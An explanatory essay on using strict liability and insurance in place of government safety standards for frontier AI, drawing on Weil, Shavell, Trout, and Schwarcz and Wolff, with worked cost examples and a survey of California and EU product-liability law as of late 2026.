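# Liability and insurance as a substitute for government safety standards in AI

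## What it would mean to leave the definition of safety to liability and insurance

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to others. Insurance is a contract in which a company takes on part of a customer's possible losses in return for a regular payment. People used both to manage the risks of dangerous activities, such as driving, long before AI. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry insurance for the injuries they cause, and the insurers who pay those claims also fund crash-safety ratings. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, uses this arrangement as a pattern for AI.

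Under this proposal, AI developers would have to pay for the harm their systems cause, and insurers would charge them according to that risk. Supporters expect developers would then spend on safety where the money prevents the most harm, so no regulator would have to define what counts as safe. Critics answer that insurers do not understand AI systems well enough to judge them, and that they will underprice rare disasters or refuse to cover them.

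### Two ways to settle how safe is safe enough

If a factory runs a steam boiler next to a row of houses, a regulator can decide in advance how safe the boiler has to be. It might prescribe conduct, such as using plates of a certain thickness, fitting a relief valve and inspecting the boiler every year. Or it might set a limit on risk, such as one expected explosion in ten thousand years of operation, and let the factory choose how to meet it. Either way, a factory that falls short breaks the law even if its boiler never explodes.

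The alternative is to set no standard and charge for the harm. If the boiler explodes, a court makes the factory pay for the houses and the injuries. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an explosion would do $8 million of damage and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, so the factory would owe an average of $8,000 a year. A second valve that halves the chance saves $4,000 a year, so the owner fits it if it costs $1,000 a year but not if it costs $10,000. That comparison determines what counts as "safe enough", and it changes when valves get cheaper or a school opens next door, without anyone amending a rule. The legal economist Steven Shavell modeled when the result is also the right one for society.

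How far the state withdraws depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of harm from a neighbor's pet tiger and from dynamite blasting rubble. Under negligence, defendants are liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A judge or jury must still decide what reasonable care for a boiler is, so a public body still defines safety, but later and one case at a time. A complete substitute for government standards therefore needs strict liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favors it for AI partly because courts would not have to determine what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. According to Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, mainstream tort theory also supports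 strict liability because AI decisions are too opaque for victims to prove negligence, though he thinks the theory is biased toward strict liability.

Neither kind of liability covers every harm. Kaminski observes in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI harms tend to be systemic, hard to trace to a cause and sometimes still in the future, which favors regulation. Weil concedes part of this. If one company publishes a model, a rival learns from it, and a third company cuts corners to keep up and hurts somebody, no court will hold the first company liable.

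### What a liability policy does

Suppose the factory now buys a liability policy for a premium of $7,000 a year. The policy has a deductible of $50,000, the part of a loss the factory pays itself, and a policy limit of $5 million, the most the insurer will pay. If the boiler explodes and the court awards the neighbors $8 million, the factory pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the rest up to $5 million, and the factory pays the remaining amount, about $3 million.

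If the factory does not have $3 million, the neighbors will not be paid in full. A firm in that position is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that it would never pay for. The neighbors may also go unpaid if the policy contains an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. The insurer protects itself by buying insurance from other insurers, called reinsurance, which keeps one bad year from bankrupting it.

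Before selling a policy, the insurer underwrites it, which means assessing the risk and deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. Suppose the factory would pay $7,000 a year without a second valve and $4,000 with one. This is a risk-rated premium, meaning that the price depends on the particular customer's risk. The owner pays an extra $3,000 every year until the valve is fitted, even if there is never an explosion.

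Insurance also weakens the incentive to take care. An owner has less reason to watch the pressure gauge once someone else bears the loss, a problem insurers call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the usual countermeasures: deductibles, risk-rated premiums, monitoring, refusing cover to customers who will not adopt certain practices, and refusing claims from customers who broke the terms. When these measures reduce harm by more than moral hazard adds, the insurer has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect. Nobody disputes that insurers sometimes achieve this, but there is disagreement about how often and under what conditions.

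Correlated losses and tail risk both strain a system of liability and insurance. A boiler insurer can pay its claims because its customers' boilers do not all explode at once. Correlated losses strike many policyholders at the same time from one cause. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect them in AI because most companies rely on models from a few developers. Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely but very large loss. Such a loss may never have appeared in any claims record, and it may exceed what anyone could pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and says that no private pool of capital could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale.

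### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for liability and insurance runs like this:

- P1: Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others.
- P2: An insurer turns that liability into a present cost that varies with the developer's conduct.
- P3: Insurers can tell safer developers from riskier ones.
- P4: Developers buy enough cover, and insurers offer it.
- P5: The price includes rare, very large losses.
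- Conclusion: developers spend on safety where it does most good, and no government body has to define safe conduct.

Without liability, AI companies have nothing to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this objection to a draft that suggested insurance alone would make AI companies bear their own costs. An insurer that expects no claims has no reason to care how its customer behaves.

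If P2 is false, insurance can leave the public worse off than liability alone. A developer that pays the same premium whatever it does has transferred its losses to the insurer and gains nothing by being careful, so the moral hazard remains unchecked.

P3 can fail even if premiums vary between firms, because they may vary with factors other than safety. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will price AI cover by a firm's size and sector. That may be enough to keep the insurers solvent, but a developer that doubled its safety budget would see no change in its premium. Trout accepts that this may happen, but argues that premiums that grow with the size of the business still discourage a firm from doing too much of a risky activity (its activity level), even if they don't affect how cautiously the firm does it (its care level). This is a fair point, but accepting it means giving up a good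 part of the conclusion, because a charge on size slows careful and careless developers alike and does not steer money toward the best precautions.

P4 can fail if developers don't buy insurance or if insurers won't sell it. A developer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, because a judgment that large would bankrupt it anyway. This is why Weil would make insurance compulsory. On the insurers' side, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes most of the insurance market as regulating AI "by withdrawal", that is, by excluding it from coverage.

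If only P5 is false, the argument still holds for everyday harm, such as a chatbot that quotes the wrong price, but fails for catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil attributes most of the expected harm from AI to scenarios so catastrophic that compensation would not be feasible. On that estimate, the argument would fail for most of the harm. Weil also doubts P5. In his 2026 essay, he says that tail risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because a catastrophe would cost more than the insurer could pay, and an insurer that cannot pay has no more at stake than a hired auditor. But he argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of AI agents, mostly reduce the uninsurable risk too.

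### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that liability and insurance can replace government safety standards has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, government specifies nothing about safety. Courts award damages, developers buy whatever insurance they choose, and standards develop out of the insurance contracts. In the weak version, government sets how much insurance developers must carry and checks that insurers can pay, but lets insurers decide what counts as safe conduct.

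Hardly anyone defends the strong claim without qualification. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, comes closest. Their model is the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which they say solved the city's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives". But they still want policymakers to assign liability more clearly. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a related libertarian argument that limited liability subsidizes risk and that liability insurance would be a better incentive.

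Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the fullest statement of the weak claim. In his scheme, the government's main jobs are to set minimum cover and enforce ordinary solvency and conduct rules, and he says that neither takes expert judgment about which AI models are safe. Two other parts of the scheme fit the claim less well. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and answer for false ones, and public oversight would remain for the risks that premiums leave out. Setting the minimum also takes more than financial judgment, because Weil's 2024 essay proposed insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and by how much. Weil has always left room for other tools. He calls liability the "ideal centerpiece" of AI regulation, and he says in *The limits of liability*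 (2024) that liability alone cannot solve public-good problems.

Cristian Trout is more cautious when he writes alone than with co-authors. In his 2025 paper, he finds that insurers could do a lot to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but are unlikely to without a carefully designed mandate. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he agrees with the skeptics that public policy needs to steer the market.

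Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, is its chief executive and a co-founder, Dattani is also a co-founder, and Trout is a research fellow. Trout finished the research for his 2025 paper before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it. The company develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported that the founders had raised $15 million and that AIUC works with large insurers to offer policies to companies that meet its standards. AIUC therefore sells the ability that P3 assumes. All three may still be right, but their confidence about P3 should count for less than evidence from people with no commercial stake.

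Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, disagree with them. They point to cyber insurance, which they say helped companies cover the costs of attacks but did little to prevent them. They call regulation in advance "the only viable path" to changing how companies safeguard their models, and would start by requiring incident reports, audits and tests.

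### Why the idea appeals for AI, and the first reply

Rules written in advance become outdated quickly when the technology changes every few months. Trout and colleagues expect government rules for AI to be either too broad or soon obsolete, and CSIS makes the same complaint about federal regulation of earlier technologies. Weil argues that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that even the companies do not know how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A regulator can require companies to adopt an existing safety measure, but it is much harder to require them to invent a better one. A company that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to try. In Weil's view, only strict liability gives companies that reason, because reasonable care requires no more than established practice.

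The drawback of this flexibility is that companies unaccountable to voters would set public safety standards. CSIS admits to some discomfort with this. State insurance regulators oversee solvency and consumer protection, but generally do not direct which risks insurers take on. CSIS responds that the alternative, a comprehensive federal law, has often failed to pass or arrived too late to be useful.

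The first objection is that insurers lack the expertise too. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that auditing an AI system takes technical experts whom most insurers are unlikely to employ. Trout likewise writes that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry, and that neither insurers nor governments have much of it. Adding insurance also gives up one of liability's advantages, which is that a jury judges a system after it has failed, when everyone knows more about what was wrong with it. An insurer has to set its premium beforehand, so it must make much the same forecast that seemed too hard for the regulator.

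Insurers' ignorance alone does not justify regulation, since Schwarcz and Wolff grant that regulators face many of the same difficulties. Weil answers that an insurer can hire the same specialists as any other assessor and, unlike an auditor, loses money when they are wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would use these specialists properly, because brokers and clients press for light assessments and an insurer that probes too hard loses customers to competitors. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how soon claims arrive. An insurer that misjudges a common kind of accident finds out within a year or two, but one that misjudges a rare catastrophe can collect premiums for a long time before discovering its mistake.

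## How liability sets a level of care without a safety rule

P1 is the premise that liability makes a developer pay for harm to others. If it holds, a developer has reason to work out for itself how careful to be. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model of that calculation. A firm spends an amount x on care. The yearly probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less and less for each extra dollar. An accident does harm h. The expected cost to society is therefore

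x + p(x)h

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest.

Suppose an AI developer's model could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and the developer has three options (the figures are invented):

| Yearly spending on care | Yearly probability of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $4 million | 1% | $10 million | $14 million |
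| $9 million | 0.8% | $8 million | $17 million |

If the developer must pay for the harm, the last column is its own yearly cost, so it spends $4 million even though no rule requires it. It turns down the $9 million option because the extra $5 million would prevent only $2 million of expected harm. A regulator who required that option would reduce accidents, but at a net cost of $3 million a year.

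Courts do not have to measure the harm very precisely for liability to set the level of care. With these numbers, the developer chooses the same level of care whether it expects to pay $400 million or $2.5 billion for an accident. If it expects to pay less than $400 million, it spends nothing on care. Several of the problems with P1 arise because expected payments fall below that amount.

### Who decides what care is reasonable

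Under strict liability, the developer makes this calculation itself, and a court needs to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, the court must also decide how much care was reasonable and whether the developer took it. Under the best-known test, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the example, the first $4 million prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a developer that doesn't spend it is negligent. A developer isn't negligent for refusing to spend the next $5 million, because that would prevent only $2 million of expected harm.

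If the court sets the standard of care correctly, negligence produces the same level of care as strict liability. A developer that spends $4 million a year on care owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $4 million instead of the $20 million it would face if it were careless. But if the court sets the wrong standard, the developer still follows it. If the court thinks no precautions were necessary, the developer takes none. If the court demands $9 million of care, the developer spends $9 million, because spending only $4 million would leave it with another $10 million in expected damages, for a total of $14 million.

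In practice, courts seldom have figures like these and rely heavily on what other firms in the industry do. Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can take less care than prudence requires. Industry custom therefore doesn't settle whether a defendant took enough care, but it is usually the easiest evidence for a defendant to produce. In frontier AI, a handful of developers set the custom, so they have a large part in setting the standard that courts would hold them to.

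Weil builds his case for strict liability on this weakness. Suppose OpenAI does all the usual safety training and testing before it releases a model, and someone then jailbreaks it (gets around its safeguards) and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil expects a negligence claim against OpenAI to fail, probably even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. After a car crash, he points out, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large SUV. He thinks courts would likewise avoid asking whether a company should have trained or released a model at all.

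Shavell shows that when courts leave that question out, an injurer can profit from an activity that makes society worse off. Suppose releasing the model would earn the developer $8 million a year before the costs in the table. Under negligence, the developer spends $4 million on care, owes nothing for accidents, and makes $4 million. Other people bear $10 million of expected harm, so the release leaves society $6 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would face the full $14 million and would not release the model. The same reasoning applies to any precaution that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An AI company's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read safety test results.

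In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic proposed a rule closer to negligence. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol had fallen short of best practices in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. Anthropic also wrote that best practices in AI safety are still the subject of original research. Weil argues that a company could therefore follow every best practice and still release something dangerous, and that the responsible choice in that case may be to wait.

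Strict liability has its own weakness when several companies contribute to one accident. Shavell considers injurers who act independently and split the damages in fixed shares. Each takes too little care because none faces the whole loss. If the developer in the example owed a third of the damages and the companies using its model owed the rest, it would expect to pay $333 million and would spend nothing on care. Negligence does better here, because a company pays for everything if it is the only one that falls short of reasonable care. Under strict liability, companies can fix the problem by deciding on precautions together. A developer and its business customers could do this in their existing contracts, but a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download does not negotiate with most of its users.

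Strict liability could also slow useful AI down. Weil replies that this would happen only when expected damages start to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. His argument works if developers and their customers collect most of the benefits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, study the case where firms don't collect all the benefits and courts make mistakes. Unpredictable lawsuits then discourage activity that society wants. Government may do better by assessing firms' risks in advance and setting safety standards, with reduced penalties, or sometimes no liability, for firms that comply. AI could easily fit this case, since many people who gain from a medical discovery never pay the company whose model helped to make it. But AI also does harm that no court will hold a developer liable for, so it isn't obvious that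 developers would be too cautious overall.

Weil also needs judges or legislators to adopt his rule. He wants courts to treat the creation of frontier models as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that includes using dynamite and keeping tigers. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, Shavell (2018) explains that courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. He considers the second condition a mistake because it exempts common activities no matter how dangerous they are. The condition is still an obstacle for Weil, because training a frontier model is uncommon but using one is an everyday activity, and the outcome might depend on which of the two a judge regards as the cause of the harm.

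### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that whether society should control a risk through liability or regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

A frontier developer knows more about its own model than a government agency does. This favors liability, especially strict liability, under which the state only has to measure harm that has already happened, whereas a regulator must estimate what each precaution would cost and achieve. But the developer still has to estimate p(x), and nobody has reliable figures like the example's 2% and 1% for a new model. Suppose the developer in the example thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size. Its three options then seem to cost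 $2 million, $5 million and $9.8 million, so it spends nothing on care. Regulators can misjudge risks too, but they have less reason to hope that the risk is small because they don't have a product to launch.

Regulation has the advantage over liability when a developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. If the developer could pay no more than $300 million, it would also spend nothing on care. The worst accidents people fear from frontier AI would cost more than any company owns.

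A developer's chance of avoiding a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would notice and would have good reason to sue. Other victims may never learn who hurt them, or even that anyone did. Shavell gives the example of people exposed to an odorless, invisible carcinogen, and says the state would often enforce the law better than they could. If only a quarter of the victims of the $1 billion accident recovered their losses, the developer would expect to pay $250 million, which again is too little to justify spending $4 million on care. Courts could correct for this by multiplying the damages, which is one argument for punitive damages.

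Liability also works less well against some defendants. Weil notes that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with no substantial assets in their country. Governments are often immune from suit, and he doubts that damages would influence officials much even without immunity. Liability would therefore do much less to encourage care if a government took over the leading AI companies.

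Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts incur costs only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone continuously. Shavell thinks this saving can matter a great deal when accidents are unlikely. It is probably modest for frontier AI, because there are few developers to supervise and a lawsuit over why a complex model failed would need expensive experts on both sides. Shavell also finds that litigants tend to spend too much disputing the size of a loss, since either side will spend up to a dollar to move the award by a dollar.

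Shavell concluded from these four considerations that liability suits the typical tort, and that significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints on conduct. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy belongs with the typical torts. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is much closer to the health hazards, because the harm could exceed the developer's assets and investigators might never trace the pathogen back to the model. Shavell's later survey allows that a combination of methods may work best, and his considerations seem to support one when a company sells a single model that poses both kinds of risk.

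### Misuse, thin harm and untraceable harm

Lawsuits work best when one company's product visibly injures one person. AI could cause harm in at least three ways that don't fit that pattern.

In cases of misuse, such as the scam run on a jailbroken model, the criminal is the obvious defendant, but the victims may never find the criminal, who may also have no money. Shavell discusses vicarious liability, a general remedy that makes one party pay for harm that another directly causes. He sees a good argument for it when the party that pays knows more about the risk, can influence the other's behavior, or has more money to pay damages. A developer that can monitor its users and cut them off fits that description well, but one that has published its model for download can do neither.

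Legislators don't always accept this logic. In 2005 the US Congress shielded gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products. Weil distinguishes AI from guns because AI developers can and do build safeguards against misuse, while nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder. Even the strict liability he proposes would cover only foreseeable harm arising from the inherent danger of the activity. That limit may not help developers much, since they test their models for dangerous uses before release and would struggle to call those uses unforeseeable.

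Liability works less well when harm is spread thinly across many people. If a shopping assistant steers 50 million people to slightly overpriced products and costs each of them $20, the total is $1 billion, but no one person loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action lets many victims sue together. For industrial pollution that continually affects millions of people, Shavell judges that even class actions would probably cost more than the alternatives if courts had to measure each victim's loss. One alternative is a tax equal to the expected harm, which needs no lawsuits but needs a government body to estimate the harm. Some harms spread this widely give nobody a claim at all. Weil says that no one could bring a tort suit over AI-generated misinformation or election interference, although he doubts that these risks are very large.

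The hardest case is when nobody can show that AI played a part in the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a hospital system misses 100 diagnoses a year for ordinary reasons, an AI tool adds another 40, and no one can tell which are which. For each patient, the chance that the tool was responsible is 40 in 140, or about 29%, so every claim fails and the developer has no financial reason to improve the tool. If the tool added 150 missed diagnoses instead, the chance would be 60%, and the developer would pay for all 250, including the 100 the tool did not cause.

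Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, in which the defendant pays each victim a share of the damages equal to the probability that it caused the harm. In the first version of the example, the developer would pay 29% of each of the 140 claims, about the same as paying in full for the 40 it caused, so it would have the right incentive. But the court would have to know how many missed diagnoses the tool added, which nobody could establish in the first place. When several companies sell similar products, courts have sometimes used market share instead. Under that approach, a company with a safer product pays as much per sale as its careless rivals, which removes most of the reward for safety.

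Opaque systems and long supply chains make causation harder to prove. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the law is unsettled on the American developer's responsibility. Tran argues that claimants in AI liability cases are generally at a disadvantage on evidence.

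### Safety research that rivals can use

Even if courts charged every developer for all the harm it caused, developers would still spend too little on safety research that also benefits other companies. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would cut expected damages by $4 million at each of five companies. It is worth $20 million in total, but no single company will pay $10 million to save $4 million, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish the result. Weil concedes this, because safety research is a public good. One company's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and ideas are hard to keep secret once someone uses them. He suggests funding the research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. So the claim that liability sends money where it does the most good holds, at most, for precautions whose benefits stay with the company that pays for them.

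### The law in late 2026

No American law makes frontier developers strictly liable for the harm their models do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Developers that fail to publish or report, or that break their own framework, face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty doesn't depend on how much harm they cause, so it doesn't correspond to h in the model.

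Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, and the best-known ruling on whether AI counts as a product went partly in their favor. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and the parties later agreed to settle. Even if AI counts as a product, its makers would not face full strict liability. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective must show that a reasonable, safer design was available, so a court still decides how safe the product should have been.

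The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a hacker exploited a weakness in the product.

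Claimants under the directive don't have to prove fault, but as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges and legislators therefore still define safety, much as they do under negligence. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* notes that if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, courts will presume it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

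To address untraceable harm, the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume both defect and causation when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their proposals, which may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption. They also describe a defense that lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. Most countries' drafts keep this defense, though Finland's excludes it. Where it applies, a developer might not have to pay for a failure that no one yet knew how to detect, which is the sort of risk Weil most wants developers to worry about.

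Many EU member states will probably miss the deadline for writing the directive into national law. Lanphear and colleagues found that, by September 2026, three of the 27 had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, dated 4 December 2026, reports that the Irish government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft. The United Kingdom is further behind. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

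The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) also leaves out many victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property, or lost data. A person who loses savings to an AI-run scam can't claim under it, nor can a company whose factory stops. The directive leaves national law on contracts and fault in place, so these victims may have other claims, but in a fault claim they usually have to prove carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove, but it formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes the EU's overall course as an inversion, from reforming liability to requiring compliance in advance.

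## How insurers change what their customers do, and whether accidents fall

Even a developer liable for every accident may pay nothing for decades, because the worst accidents are rare. An insurance premium is due every year. P2 is the premise that an insurer turns liability into a present cost that varies with the developer's conduct. The variation matters because a fixed premium can make accidents more likely than liability alone would.

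Suppose a developer's model could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and the developer buys a policy that covers the full amount from an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. An insurer that can see how careful the developer is will charge $20 million a year if the developer takes no precautions, $10 million if it spends $4 million on precautions, and $8 million if it spends $9 million. An insurer that can't see how careful the developer is might charge $10 million regardless.

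| Yearly spending on care | Premium that follows conduct | Total cost | Flat premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $4 million | $10 million | $14 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| $9 million | $8 million | $17 million | $10 million | $19 million |

When the premium depends on how much care the developer takes, the developer faces the same costs as it did without insurance, so it still spends $4 million on care. With a flat premium, precautions save it no money, so it spends nothing and the yearly chance of an accident doubles from 1% to 2%. The insurer can't fix this problem, called moral hazard, by raising the price. A flat premium of $20 million would cover the extra claims, but the developer would still spend nothing, because its total cost would be $20 million with no spending on care and $24 million or $29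 million if it spent $4 million or $9 million.

The insurer's pricing doesn't have to be very accurate, though. The precaution costs $4 million and reduces expected claims by $10 million, so the developer will take it for any discount above $4 million. An insurer that offers a discount of only half the reduction in claims, or $5 million, will still get the developer to take the precaution, but a third, or about $3.3 million, is too little.

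So far, insurance has only matched the care that liability produced without it. It can increase care if the developer owns just $300 million. Without insurance, this developer spends nothing on care and expects to lose $6 million a year. A flat premium couldn't make it less careful, and a premium that depends on its conduct would raise its spending on care to $4 million. But the developer wouldn't choose to buy that policy, because its yearly cost would rise from $6 million to $14 million. The firms whose conduct insurance could improve most are therefore the least likely to want it, which is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory.

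### What an insurer has to know

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue catalog the methods insurers use to reduce their customers' losses. These methods differ greatly in how much the insurer has to know.

Risk-rated premiums require the most knowledge. The insurer has to estimate how much each precaution reduces expected claims and find out whether the customer is taking it. Insurers get some of this information from application forms and site surveys, and some from bureaus that pool the records of many companies. They can also adjust the premium to the customer's own past claims, which is called experience rating. Experience rating doesn't require the insurer to understand precautions, but it does require frequent accidents. If a delivery company has a dozen collisions a year, its insurer can soon tell how risky it is. The developer in the example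 would have an accident every 50 years on average if it were careless and every 100 years if it were careful, so its claims record would probably be blank either way.

An insurer needs almost no knowledge to use a deductible, because the deductible gives the customer its own reason to take care. For rare disasters, however, the deductible would have to be enormous. The $4 million precaution lowers the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, so under a flat premium the developer would pay for it only if the deductible were more than $400 million. A $50 million deductible would make the precaution worth only $500,000 a year to the developer. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the leading academic critics of regulation by insurance, argue that a deductible is really an absence of insurance. Trout answers that even small deductibles can change behavior more than their size would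 suggest, and cites a well-known experiment with health insurance. That experiment seems less relevant to how a company weighs a one in a hundred chance of disaster than to how often people visit a doctor.

An insurer can also make cover conditional on a particular practice, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor login. Conditions are easier to write than discounts because the insurer needs to know only that the practice is worth having and that the customer follows it, not how much it is worth to each customer. They are also much more like government rules, because they impose the same requirement however much it costs each customer to comply.

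Insurers inspect customers to check whether they do what they promised. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, describe pollution insurers that send engineers to see how a landfill is built and where the waste goes. Some car insurers get similar information from devices that record how a customer drives. According to Trout, a US study found that drivers who accepted this monitoring were already safer than average, and became 30% safer after accepting it. Only the second effect reduces accidents, and an insurer that saw only its claims falling could easily confuse the two. Inspection also carries a legal risk for insurers, because courts sometimes hold them liable when they take on serious safety work for a customer and do it badly.

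To refuse a customer, an insurer only has to recognize a risk it doesn't want. The refusal matters if the customer can't operate without insurance. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that most people need a mortgage to buy a house, and lenders require homeowners' insurance. Most states forbid driving without liability cover, and it is hard to practice law or medicine without a policy. In these cases, an insurer's refusal works almost like the loss of a license. A company can ignore the refusal if it can lawfully operate without insurance and has enough cash to do so.

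Insurers can postpone much of their checking until someone makes a claim. They accept the answers on most applications, investigate the few customers who later have a loss, and cancel the policy if they find an important falsehood. This is much cheaper than checking everyone. Suppose the developer promised to spend $4 million on safeguards but didn't. If it expected the insurer to discover this after an accident, it would face a 2% chance each year of paying $1 billion itself, an expected cost of $20 million, so it would do better to keep its promise. But if the insurer refuses to pay, the victims depend on the developer's own money. If the developer has only $300 million, they lose most of their compensation.

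Insurers can pay for safety research without knowing anything about individual customers, but they need enough of the market to recover the cost in lower claims. They can also lobby for government rules, as car insurers did with airbags. In 1981 the US government dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, sued, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that the government hadn't given adequate reasons for dropping the rule. The airbag campaign probably saved lives, and supporters of regulation by insurance often cite it. But it is awkward evidence for doing without government standards, because the insurers were asking the government to set a standard they had been unable to bring about through premiums.

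### Outsourcing regulation

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can replace or add to government regulation because they have better information and stronger reasons to use it well. Insurers see thousands of claims, including those that settle, while courts see only the evidence that the two sides present in the few disputes that reach a judge. An insurer that misjudges a risk also loses money, or loses customers to a competitor with more accurate prices, whereas a government agency doesn't pay for the accidents that result from its mistakes.

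They also think prices are better than mandates. A regulator usually has to decide whether everyone must install a sprinkler. An insurer can offer a discount equal to the losses a sprinkler prevents and let each owner decide. Owners who can install one cheaply will do so, while those who would have to tear out a historic ceiling will pay the higher premium. The premium works like a tax on the harm each customer is expected to cause, so it discourages people from doing a dangerous activity too much as well as from doing it carelessly.

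Insurers often turn vague law into simpler rules. Negligence law requires drivers to take reasonable care, but a claims adjuster settling hundreds of collisions will presume that the rear driver was at fault in a rear-end collision. Insurers also encourage precautions that mainly help other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Because LoJack deters car theft in general, an owner who buys it gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers many cars gets more of that benefit, and insurers have often given owners who install LoJack a 20% discount.

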